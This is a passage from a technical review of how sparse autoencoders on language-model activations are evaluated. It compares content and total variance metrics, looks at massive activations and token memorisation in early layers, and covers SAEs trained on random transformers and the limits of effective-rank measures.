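To see how much the effect matters in practice, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with 64 active. For most models, they trained several SAEs from different random starts. They then compared total and content FVU for nine of the models on 200,000 tokens of held-out Wikipedia text.

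The two scores rank the models very differently. By total FVU, the SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B are the best of the nine at 0.04%, and those for Gemma-2-9B are the worst at 6.7%. By content FVU, Qwen-2.5-7B is last at 33%, and Gemma-2-9B is in the middle at 21.7%. PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, so total FVU understates its content error by a factor of about 890. Like content FVU, delta loss ranks Qwen-2.5-7B below Gemma-2-9B, at 0.115 versus 0.080.

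PC1 also takes up latents. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B use about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan avoid this with a method they call PC1 bypass. They subtract the mean and the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to its output. Content FVU fell in every model, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the others. Delta loss fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by up to 11% in the others. Part of the gain comes from the extra number used to represent the PC1 component, but in Qwen-2.5-7B almost all of the gain remained when the SAE had one fewer latent to compensate.

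Content FVU shouldn't replace total FVU, because models depend on PC1. Setting PC1 to its overall average raises the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Setting it instead to its average at each position in the text brings the loss back to 2.60, so in this model PC1 carries almost no information beyond position. The same is nearly true of GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using position averages gives a loss of 4.44, compared with 2.58 for the intact model, so PC1 must also carry other information there.

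### Early and middle layers by content FVU

Delisle and Tan also evaluated SAEs released by other groups. Content FVU is typically 2.1 times total FVU for Gemma 3 and 1.49 times for Pythia, but only 1.02 to 1.05 times for Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Preprocessing accounts for some of these low ratios. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation to the same length, and the ratio for one of them is 1.03 on the rescaled vectors but 10.9 on the originals.

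The gap between content FVU and total FVU is largest in the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a separate suite from the one by He, Wang and colleagues. The team removed activations of extreme length before training but did not state the cutoff. It noted that in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these activations come mostly from the first token. When the evaluation includes all tokens, content FVU is typically about 99 times total FVU. Delisle and Tan then excluded activations longer than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio to about 1.03.

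For each model, the table includes SAEs with the same width and similar L0. Layer numbers follow the releases, and in the Gemma and Llama suites layer 6 is the output of the seventh block. The filtered rows for Qwen3-8B use the cutoff of five times the median, and the L0 values for that model are nominal.

| Model | Layer | Width | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 16K | 38 | 22.6% | 23.8% |
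| Gemma 2 2B | 12 | 16K | 42 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 16K | 38 | 29.0% | 30.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 16K | 114 | 22.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 16K | 127 | 18.1% | 28.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35 | 16K | 122 | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 16K | 58 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 16K | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 16K | 62 | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 128K | 35 | 33.4% | 33.9% |
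| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 128K | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 128K | 32 | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 7 | 64K | 50 | 102% | 17,843% |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 18 | 64K | 50 | 22.5% | 2,077% |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 30 | 64K | 50 | 7.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered | 7 | 64K | 50 | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered | 18 | 64K | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered | 30 | 64K | 50 | 28.4% | 30.8% |

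In Gemma 2 9B, the choice of metric reverses the order of the layers. Layer 21 has the lowest total FVU of the three layers but the highest content FVU, and it uses more latents than layer 9. The reversal is larger in Qwen3-8B, where layer 7 is about fourteen times worse than layer 30 when all tokens are included but the best of the three layers when the extreme tokens are excluded. The absurd content figures come from applying the SAEs to a kind of vector that was excluded from their training.

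In four of the five models, the earliest layer has the lowest content FVU. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, where layer 6 is slightly worse than layer 16. Cagnetta and Acevedo reach a compatible result for five models, including Qwen3-8B, where a few massive-activation tokens account for essentially all the error in layers 6 to 15. Once they exclude such tokens, the SAEs recover more than 70% of the squared length of the activations at every layer. This share is lowest in Llama-3-8B and the second half of Qwen3-8B. Like He, Shu and colleagues, they don't subtract the mean, which makes the scores look better.

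But layer 6 is not one of the earliest layers, and Delisle and Tan report no content FVU for the embedding output or any of the first three blocks. They give PC1's share of the variance at the embedding only for Pythia-160M, where the second-largest direction holds 4.4% of the variance, almost as much as PC1. Removing PC1 there would therefore change little.

Content FVU can't exceed total FVU divided by 1 − w₁, where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, and this gives a rough bound for GPT-2. Bloom's SAE leaves 0.85% of the variance at the embedding unexplained. If that is the usual pooled score, PC1 would have to account for about 94% of the embedding variance for content FVU to reach the 14% that Delisle and Tan find in the middle of the model. That seems unlikely before any MLP has run, but someone should measure it, since Bloom's SAEs are public. It would be more useful to measure content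 FVU at a fixed L0 from the embedding through the first seven or so blocks, in several models.

### Early errors pass through more blocks

Delta loss doesn't depend on how variance is distributed, but it has a bias of its own. When a reconstruction with error e replaces an activation, the stream at the end of the model changes by

e + (changes in the outputs of all later sublayers)

The second term is zero after the last block, but after the first block it includes every remaining attention and MLP sublayer, and attention also spreads the error to later positions. Later sublayers could correct an error, but they may well make it worse, so the same FVU would probably degrade the model's output more at an early layer.

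Delisle and Tan showed how severe this can be by removing PC1 from the output of the second block's MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, which raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the original PC1 value halfway through the model only reduced the loss to 10.82, presumably because the blocks in between had already computed with the wrong input. By comparison, a similar edit at the halfway point, setting PC1 to its average, gave the loss of 4.61 mentioned above. Qwen-2.5-7B behaves in the same way, but in GPT-2, removing PC1 from either of two early MLPs left the loss almost unchanged. These edits are also much cruder than the errors of a trained SAE.

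With actual SAEs, the effect of depth looks smaller. Delisle and Tan compared layers 3, 12 and 23 of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 94%, 93% and 11% of the variance, respectively. With the SAE in place, the model's loss was 3.25, 3.23 and 3.67. An error at layer 3 passes through nine more blocks than one at layer 12, yet the loss is only 0.02 higher. The loss is by far the highest at layer 23, the last layer, which has no blocks after it. In Bloom's table for GPT-2, delta loss is also highest at the last layer.

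In the same experiment, SAE latents were less reproducible at layer 3 than at later layers, and PC1 does not explain the gap. Only 30% of the latents at layer 3 had a close match in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with 63% at layer 12 and 65% at layer 23. Bypassing PC1 raised the match rate for the 50 most important latents at layer 3 from 14% to 68%, but lowered the rate across the whole dictionary to 23%. The comparison is based on two training runs.

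Longer propagation can't explain the dip in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B either, because errors in layers 0 and 1 pass through even more blocks, and He, Wang and colleagues found little damage from them. Massive activations remain a better candidate if they first appear at layer 2.

If massive activations cause the dip, it should start at layer 6 in Qwen3-8B rather than layer 2. Sun and colleagues place the source of the model's massive activations in its seventh block. This is layer 6 in the numbering of He, Wang and colleagues, whose SAEs for this model cover layers 0 to 8.

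### One L0 and one width for every layer

Many suites, including *Qwen-Scope*, use the same dictionary width and number of active latents for every layer of a model. This probably favors the early layers, whose vectors have fewer parts to describe.

Massive activations add to this bias under TopK. Even on ordinary tokens, the standard SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B use about 27 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving about 37 for everything else. At the embedding, where no direction dominates, nearly all 64 would be available for content. Two layers with the same nominal L0 can therefore have very different numbers of latents available for content.

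A fairer comparison would be how many active latents each layer needs to reach the same content FVU. The released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B allow a rough answer. With 16K latents, 38 of them active, layer 6 leaves 23.8% of the content variance unexplained. Layer 12 still leaves 25.7% with 81 active, so it needs more than twice as many for the same score. Width also matters. In GPT-2, doubling the width reduced content FVU from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it to 11.3%. A layer's advantage of two or three points could therefore easily disappear under different settings.

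### Which tokens count

Leaving out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, as Lieberum and colleagues do, sharply lowers PC1's share in some models. When Delisle and Tan excluded the first position, the share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma 2 2B, they had to exclude the other special tokens as well to lower it from 77% to 15%. Excluding tokens made little difference in Pythia-160M, where the share fell only from 92% to 88%, and none in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stayed at 99.7%.

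Counting special tokens lowers total FVU at layers with massive activations but should barely affect the embedding, where the vectors are not yet extreme. This biases the comparison against the earliest layers. Excluding special tokens removes some or all of that bias, depending on the model, but the SAE then has to be evaluated on the same kinds of positions it was trained on. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the extreme activations and then used them at every position, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for standard SAEs. Delta loss measured this way would mostly reflect how the SAE handles a few tokens it was not trained on.

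Short evaluation texts make middle layers look easier to reconstruct. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error in the middle of Gemma 2 9B is close to zero at the start of a text and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. Text length can't have the same effect at the embedding of a model with rotary position encoding, where a token's vector is the same at every position.

Short texts also contain a larger proportion of first tokens, which increases PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan evaluated one released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on texts of 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens. Content FVU hardly changed, at 19.4%, 18.9% and 17.8%, but total FVU, the usual score, rose fivefold, from 2.4% to 6.3% and then 11.9%.

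## Token identity and the embedding as a lookup table

An SAE can score well at the embedding output of a rotary model by memorising the vocabulary. If SAEs do this, many latents should respond to a single token, and error should rise once attention mixes in context.

### How far memorising can go

One can write down a memorising SAE without training it. Let e_t be the embedding of token t, and give each token a latent whose encoder and decoder both use the direction u_t = e_t/‖e_t‖. When the input is e_t, the latent for token s computes

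u_s · e_t = ‖e_t‖·cos(e_s, e_t)

The cosine is 1 for the token's own latent and smaller for all the others, as long as no two embeddings point in the same direction. A TopK SAE with k = 1 therefore keeps the token's latent and outputs ‖e_t‖·u_t, which equals e_t.

The same construction works for a table of random numbers. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction also becomes trivial at the opposite extreme, when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions.

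A dictionary narrower than the vocabulary has to leave some tokens out or build them from shared parts. The cost of leaving out the rarest tokens depends on how often they occur. Under Zipf's law, a rough regularity of natural text, the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r. The n most common of V tokens then make up a share of the text equal to

H(n)/H(V), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

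The narrowest Gemma Scope dictionaries have 16,384 latents, and H(16,384) is about 10.28. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, H(V) is about 11.40, so 16,384 single-token latents would cover 90% of occurrences. For a vocabulary of 256,000, like Gemma's, H(V) is about 13.03, and they would cover 79%. Doubling the dictionary adds five or six percentage points of coverage. Covering 99% of occurrences for GPT-2 would take about 45,000 latents, almost one for every token.

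The uncovered share, 10% or 21%, equals the FVU under some simple assumptions. Suppose that the SAE reconstructs covered tokens exactly and replaces all others with the mean embedding. If token t has frequency p_t and squared distance d_t² from the mean, then

FVU = (sum of p_t·d_t² over uncovered tokens)/(sum of p_t·d_t² over all tokens)

If rare tokens are on average as far from the mean as common ones, the distances cancel and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) equals the uncovered share of the text. The FVU would be higher if rare tokens were farther from the mean, and lower if they were rarer than Zipf's law predicts.

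The least realistic assumption is that uncovered tokens get no latent. Even with one active latent, an SAE can approximate an uncovered token using the direction of a similar one. If the two directions have cosine c, the best multiple of the similar token's direction leaves 1 − c² of the squared length unexplained. The forum post *Tokenized SAEs* reports that pairs such as "cat" and "Cat" generally have cosines between 0.5 and 0.8 in GPT-2, so this approximation would leave between 75% and 36% unexplained. A larger L0 does better because the SAE can use more latents to reconstruct the remainder.

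Bloom's SAE for GPT-2's embedding output probably does more than copy the most common rows of the embedding table. If each of its roughly 19,700 live latents represented one token, they would cover 92% of occurrences, which suggests an FVU of about 8%, but the actual FVU is 0.85%. The SAE's L0 averages 12, so it could use one latent for each common token and more than 100 for each rare one. The FVU comparison is rough because GPT-2's embedding output also includes position vectors.

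An SAE that uses 100 directions from a pool of almost 20,000 could approximate nearly any vector of 768 numbers, so a close approximation doesn't mean it has found meaningful parts.

### Latents that represent single tokens

SAEs deeper in a model also use many latents for token identity. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), the paper that accompanies the forum post, estimates that 35% to 45% of the latents in Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

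They trace this to the training data. In a large collection of web text, many short sequences of tokens are more than a million times as frequent as others, so an SAE that minimises its average error will fit the common ones best. In line with this, Dooms and Wilhelm found that the error on single tokens falls as their frequency rises at layers 5, 8 and 11. The same pressure applies to newer designs. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that Temporal SAEs, which encourage neighbouring tokens to have related codes, still learn to reproduce the vector at each individual token.

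To identify the latents involved, Dooms and Wilhelm ran GPT-2 on every token by itself after a start-of-text marker. At layer 8, 76% of the latents activated for at least one token. These responses partly predicted what the latents did in longer texts. The token with the strongest response matched for 39% of them, and at least one token matched for 66%. The first 21 latents at that layer included ones for "Pier", "told" and "With", and others for small groups, such as weeks, months and years.

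The residual stream stays close to the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm took the residual stream vector at the last token of each of about 38,000 prompts and compared it with the vectors that single tokens produce in isolation. At every layer of every model they tested, the nearest match was the prompt's own last token more than 20% of the time, counting variants that differ only in case or spacing as the same token. One of the models, Gemma 2B, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a random guess would almost never be right.

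### Giving the SAE a lookup table

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to hand the SAE the token's identity, so that the latents don't have to encode it:

f(a_t) = ReLU(W_enc(a_t − b_dec) + b_enc)

â_t = W_dec·f(a_t) + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

Here a_t is the activation at a position where the current token is t, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. W_lookup is a table with one learned vector per vocabulary entry, and the SAE adds the vector for t regardless of context. The encoder is unchanged, but the latents only need to reconstruct what the table leaves out. At the embedding output of a rotary model, the table could equal the embedding table, which would leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct.

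The table's starting values come from running the model on each token in isolation:

W_lookup(t) = α·A(start marker, t) and W_enc = (1 − α)·W_decᵀ

A is the activation that the model produces at t, and α sets how the reconstruction is initially split between the table and the SAE. Setting α to 0.5 worked well throughout. The table also needs a learning rate up to 100 times higher than the rest of the SAE, because each of its rows changes only when its token occurs.

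Dooms and Wilhelm also estimated how much of the isolated-token activation the table holds after training. In GPT-2, the estimate falls from about 0.6 at layer 5 to 0.5 at layer 11, as one would expect if activations gradually depend less on token identity and more on context. But according to the forum post, the result depends on the initial α, so it is not a clean measurement of the token's share.

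At layer 8 of GPT-2, Tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active latents. With 30 active latents, they outperformed ordinary SAEs at every layer from 5 to 11 and reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores six to ten times faster. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested three layers of Pythia-1.4B with 50 active latents. The table gives the increase in the model's prediction loss as a fraction of its normal loss.

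| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary TopK SAE | Tokenized SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The benefit shrinks with depth, which again fits a declining role for token identity. These SAEs were undertrained, however, with only 70 million tokens.

Fewer than 5% of the latents in the layer 8 Tokenized SAEs activated strongly on a single token in isolation. In a blind rating of 20 latents per SAE, on a complexity scale from 1 (a latent for single tokens) to 5, the average score rose from 1.7 for standard TopK SAEs to 3.0 for tokenized ones. Dooms and Wilhelm call the rating result preliminary because the sample is so small.

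Dooms and Wilhelm report that, in the layer 8 comparison, a training error left the standard SAE's lookup table at its initial values. The curve for this SAE therefore probably understates what a learned table would achieve. The TopK results across layers don't depend on this SAE.

The table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 latents, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. When a reader of *Tokenized SAEs* raised this, the authors replied that a Tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents also beats an ordinary one with 49,152, which makes the total number of vectors roughly equal. But the ordinary SAE was still improving slightly faster when training stopped, and it used one fewer vector per token, because the Tokenized SAE adds a table row to its 30 active latents. Size probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, but this comparison doesn't show how much would remain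 if the two SAEs were matched exactly.

The evidence for the earliest layers is indirect because Dooms and Wilhelm trained nothing before layer 5, but two of their results suggest that the table would matter even more there. The learned table rows identify the last token of a 128-token prompt with 98% accuracy at layer 5, compared with 88% at layer 10. Between 10% and 50% of the latents in the Tokenized SAEs never activated, with the most at the earliest layers they trained. This would be expected if the table leaves less for the latents to explain in earlier layers, although they had not determined the cause.

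### SAEs on random transformers

If memorising tokens is enough for a good score, an SAE should also do well on an untrained transformer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its TopK SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active.

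They compared the trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. Another had all its weights replaced with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. The third was the same but kept the trained embeddings. In all three, each token still has one consistent embedding.

Another version, used as a control, kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, which removed the token's identity from the input.

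The random versions resembled the trained model in explained variance and in the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The control was often far worse. Its reconstruction error tended to grow from layer to layer, while the error of the other versions tended to fall.

Interpretability scores followed the same pattern. For each of 100 latents per SAE, Heap and colleagues gave a language model examples of text that activate the latent and had it write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the three smallest models, scores declined with depth.

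The trained model and its random versions did differ in how many tokens each latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a latent's activation over tokens, which is 0 if the latent activates on only one token. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained model, but was generally lower and did not rise in the random versions.

The table lists latents that Heap and colleagues sampled at random from Pythia-6.9B, two for each layer and version. The random version is the one with trained embeddings. Two latents are far too few to compare layers, but they illustrate the pattern.

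| Layer | Trained: entropy | Trained: score | Random: entropy | Random: score | Control: entropy | Control: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.22, 0.11 | 0.80, 0.93 | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.23 | 0.99, 0.84 | 0.35, 0.07 | 0.62, 0.95 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.12, 0.37 | 0.83, 0.66 | 0.58, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.84, 0.97 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.52, 0.65 | 0.48, 0.53 |
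| 16 | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.00, 0.15 | 0.97, 0.67 | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.49 |

At layer 0, the trained model's latents are almost pure token detectors. One of them responds to the fragment "Kre" in names such as Kreep, Kreikas and Kreber. Its explanation, words starting with "Re", is wrong but still scores 0.96. In the version where even the embeddings are random, a layer 0 latent responds to "Pul", as in Pulitzer. Nothing in those embeddings relates one token to another, so the latent can only reflect the token's identity.

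### Sparsity inherited from the text

The random versions receive the same input text as the trained model, and text is already a sparse code. Let o_t be a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. The embedding is then E·o_t, where E is the embedding table. Multiplying the embedding by any matrix W gives (WE)·o_t, where o_t still has only one active entry. Heap and colleagues make the same argument for sparse inputs in general. If x = Dz + noise, with only a few entries of z active, then Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, so a random matrix W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse code z unchanged.

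A random network may also create some of the sparsity. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues built inputs from a few active features at a time. SAEs represented these inputs much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. After both passed through an untrained MLP, most of the difference disappeared, because the MLP's output was fairly sparse regardless of the input. The researchers leave open whether preserved or newly created sparsity matters more in random transformers.

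If early sparsity comes mainly from the text, only the difference between a trained model's score and a random model's could be evidence of learned features in the first layers.

The same reasoning helps to explain why error rises after the embedding in GPT-2. Leaving position and rescaling aside, the output of one attention head in the first block is

a₁·(WE)·o₁ + a₂·(WE)·o₂ + …

with one term for each token the head can attend to and a as the attention weights. A lookup code for this vector needs an active entry for every token that receives much weight. Each head also has its own W, so GPT-2's 12 heads would need about 600,000 directions between them, on top of the 50,257 for the embeddings. Memorising works at the embedding but becomes impractical one sublayer later.

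Random transformers also attend to tokens, but their reconstruction error tended to fall with depth. This may be because untrained heads spread their attention more evenly. The average of many tokens varies little from one position to the next, which makes it easy to reconstruct. The falling error in the trained Pythia models is harder to interpret because massive activations alone could produce it.

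Interpretability scores do sometimes distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found this in a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues found a gap in Pythia-70M that narrowed in larger models. Dictionary width grew with model size, from about 33,000 latents to 262,000, so the gap might have narrowed because the larger SAEs had room for every token in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. An extra test on Pythia-1B is evidence against this explanation. SAEs with only about 4,000 latents reconstructed much worse, but their interpretability scores hardly changed for either the trained or the random versions. However, by the Zipf calculation, 4,000 latents could still cover more than three quarters of token occurrences.

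*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the transformer, keeping its encoder or decoder at or near random values. Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better at identifying known concepts with single latents in only 21 of 30, and at editing the model's behaviour in only 20 of 30. The comparisons cover layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The same check would reveal more at the embedding, where random vectors can already give a perfect score.

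### Structure inside token embeddings

A lookup table treats "walk", "Walk" and "walked" as unrelated entries. If trained embeddings contain separate directions for the word, the capital letter and the past tense, a good dictionary should include them, and it would be unfair to compare those embeddings with a random table, which has no such directions.

There is good evidence for some of these parts. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, calculated the average difference between the embeddings of pairs such as "walk" and "walked". They then added this offset to the embeddings of other base words:

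e(walked) ≈ e(walk) + e(past tense)

To test the sums, they substituted each one for a token in a prompt and checked whether the model produced the intended word. The table shows how often this worked in Llama 3 8B, with the number of words tested in brackets. Words outside the vocabulary normally need several tokens, so the model had never received them as single vectors.

| Change to the base word | Words in the vocabulary | Words outside it |
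|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 80% (6,000) | 72% (8,400) |
| Plural noun | 92% (800) | 30% (3,400) |
| Past tense | 71% (600) | 9% (2,900) |
| Comparative adjective | 40% (30) | 3% (400) |
| Derived word, such as "walker" | 31% (51) | 0% (31,400) |

Capitalisation does best because it also works for words that the model never had as single tokens. The figures for words in the vocabulary are slightly inflated because the average offsets came from those same words. The test also doesn't directly measure squared error. The model can treat a sum as "walked" even when the sum differs substantially from the actual embedding.

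Results were similar in other languages. The offset for capitalization worked for 97% of Spanish and Russian words in the vocabulary, while the offsets for verb forms worked for 67% of Spanish ones. Reif and colleagues calculated the offsets separately for each language, so these results don't show whether the embeddings have a direction that represents which language a word belongs to.

Even if all these sums were exact, they would shrink the dictionary only modestly. The GPT-4 tokenizer has about 100,000 entries, of which 24,600 are whole English words. Ignoring case reduces these to 17,700, and combining inflected and derived forms reduces them to 14,300. A dictionary that used all these relations would need about 10,300 fewer latents, which still leaves almost 90,000.

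The evidence is weaker for the leading space that separates " The" from "The". *Tokenized SAEs* reports that the learned table vectors of such variants are similar, with a median cosine of 0.89 between a token's vector and its nearest neighbour. But the two vectors in a pair can be close without the offset between them being the same from pair to pair, and a component common to all the vectors would also raise the cosine.

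A token's spelling seems to be a poor candidate for an SAE latent. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) trained small neural networks to predict the first five letters of a token from its embedding and tested them on held-out tokens. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy was above 80% for the first letter but fell steadily for later ones. In Amber, a model with only 32,000 tokens, even the first letter was hard to recover. Linear classifiers failed altogether. An SAE latent applies a threshold to a linear function of the embedding, so it is unlikely to detect a letter that only a nonlinear classifier can recover.

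Some surface information is linear but mixed with other information. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the weights of particular attention heads in Llama-2-7b to pick out parts of the hidden state. In the part picked out by heads that copy literal tokens, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gives "dancing". In the part picked out by heads that copy meanings, relations such as Athens to Greece held 80% of the time, compared with 47% in the full hidden states. These are activations inside the model rather than raw embeddings, but they suggest that a vector can contain regular structure that is hard to see when the whole vector is used.

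An SAE may also miss parts that exist, because its training objective favours whole tokens. Suppose that the embedding of "walked" is exactly the sum of a "walk" direction and a past-tense direction. The SAE can represent it with one latent for each direction or with a single latent for "walked". The single latent has an L0 of 1 instead of 2. It also has the lowest possible L1 penalty, because when unit-length directions add up to a vector, their activations sum to at least the vector's length. Sharing latents between tokens helps only when the dictionary is too narrow to give each token its own.

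Dooms and Wilhelm found the corresponding trend at layer 8 of GPT-2. Small SAEs had no room for individual tokens, medium ones had latents for groups of related tokens, and large ones had latents for specific tokens. Widening a dictionary in the early layers could therefore improve its score while removing the shared parts researchers are looking for.

Very common properties are also hard to represent sparsely. Most English words follow a space, so a latent for the leading space would be active much of the time. Researchers often regard such dense latents as training artifacts, as Bloom did. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them reflect real properties, including part of speech. When they removed the directions that dense latents represent and retrained the SAE, fewer new dense latents appeared.

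Word vectors can be converted into sparse codes with readable parts. *Compressing Word Embeddings* (2015) converted GloVe vectors, which are built from word co-occurrence counts, into a sparse code with 1,024 dimensions. Among the seven strongest dimensions for "motorbike", one grouped words about vehicles, another racing and another clothes. Others had no obvious theme. The top words for one of these included "electrons" and "pulpit".

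An SAE must be tested on words it did not see in training to rule out memorisation. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on GloVe vectors and held back 10% of the words for evaluation. The SAEs could describe the GloVe vectors more sparsely than matched Gaussian noise, but the advantage was smaller than for their toy data, which was built entirely from sparse features. GloVe therefore seems to contain some shared sparse structure, though less than the toy data.

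The embeddings of current language models may have less regular structure than those of older ones. On the project page for *Vocab Diet*, Reif and colleagues report that the regular offsets for word forms weaken as vocabularies grow, and that models with large vocabularies represent inflected forms more like separate words. The embeddings of these large-vocabulary models are closer to a plain lookup table, and they have the most tokens for a dictionary to cover.

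## Effective rank and why it does not settle the question

An SAE can add up only a few directions per token, but this doesn't force it to leave out most of the variance when activations vary in many directions, as the lookup table already suggests. GPT-2's 50,257 token embeddings can fill every direction of the residual stream, and a dictionary with one latent per token still reconstructs each of them exactly. So although it is largely true that early activations vary in many directions in the models researchers have measured, this geometry alone doesn't explain the trouble in the earliest layers.

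### Counting dimensions

To measure how widely a set of activations spreads, researchers usually subtract the mean and find the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they hold. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th component and pᵢ its share of the total. Two common summaries are

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ² = 1/Σ pᵢ²

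The participation ratio and the effective rank both equal r when r directions share all the variance equally. When the variance is spread unevenly, they can differ widely. If one of 768 directions holds half the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 4 and the effective rank is 55.

Other definitions give different numbers. The original effective rank, which *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) restates, uses singular values, which are proportional to √λᵢ, instead of variances, and gives 708 for the same data. *DOTResize* (2025) counts the components needed to exceed 99% of the variance, which here is 753. A reported "effective rank" therefore means little without its formula. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, state that effective rank is at most the exponential of the entropy of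 the variances. With the original definition, the inequality is reversed. Here the effective rank is 708 and the exponential is 55.

Intrinsic dimension measures something more local. If N(r) is the average number of other points within distance r of a point, then

intrinsic dimension = d log N(r)/d log r, for small r

Doubling the radius r around a data point doubles the number of points within it on a curve and quadruples the number on a surface, so a curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a surface has an intrinsic dimension of 2. A curve that bends through 100 directions still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although its effective rank may be close to 100.

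None of these numbers measures sparsity. Effective rank and participation ratio depend only on the covariance, so they can't distinguish two datasets with the same covariance. Intrinsic dimension also depends on shape, but a long, bent curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and an SAE may still need many latents to cover it. Intrinsic dimension is also hard to apply to token embeddings, because they are a finite set of points and none has any neighbours within a small enough distance r.

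### Same covariance, opposite codes

If 768 token vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to each other and occur equally often, their covariance has 767 equal eigenvalues and one zero (subtracting the mean removes one direction). The effective rank and the participation ratio are therefore both 767, almost the maximum. Yet a dictionary with one latent per token reconstructs every vector with an L0 of 1 and no error.

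Now draw vectors from a Gaussian distribution with exactly the same mean and covariance. Every measure based on the covariance is unchanged, but no dictionary of realistic size gives a good code with few active latents. A counting argument shows why. With k active latents out of m, each reconstruction lies in one of C(m, k) subspaces, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents. The chance that any particular subspace contains at least a share f of a random vector's squared length is roughly

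exp(−(d/2)·[κ ln(κ/f) + (1 − κ) ln((1 − κ)/(1 − f))]), with κ = k/d

Here d is the number of dimensions. No dictionary can do much better than the value of f at which C(m, k) times this chance equals 1. The table applies the argument to a dictionary of 24,576 latents, the width of Bloom's SAEs.

| Active latents | Unexplained variance, token vectors | Unexplained variance, Gaussian vectors |
|---|---|---|
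| 1 | 0% | at least 97% |
| 12 | 0% | at least 72% |
| 64 | 0% | at least 21% |

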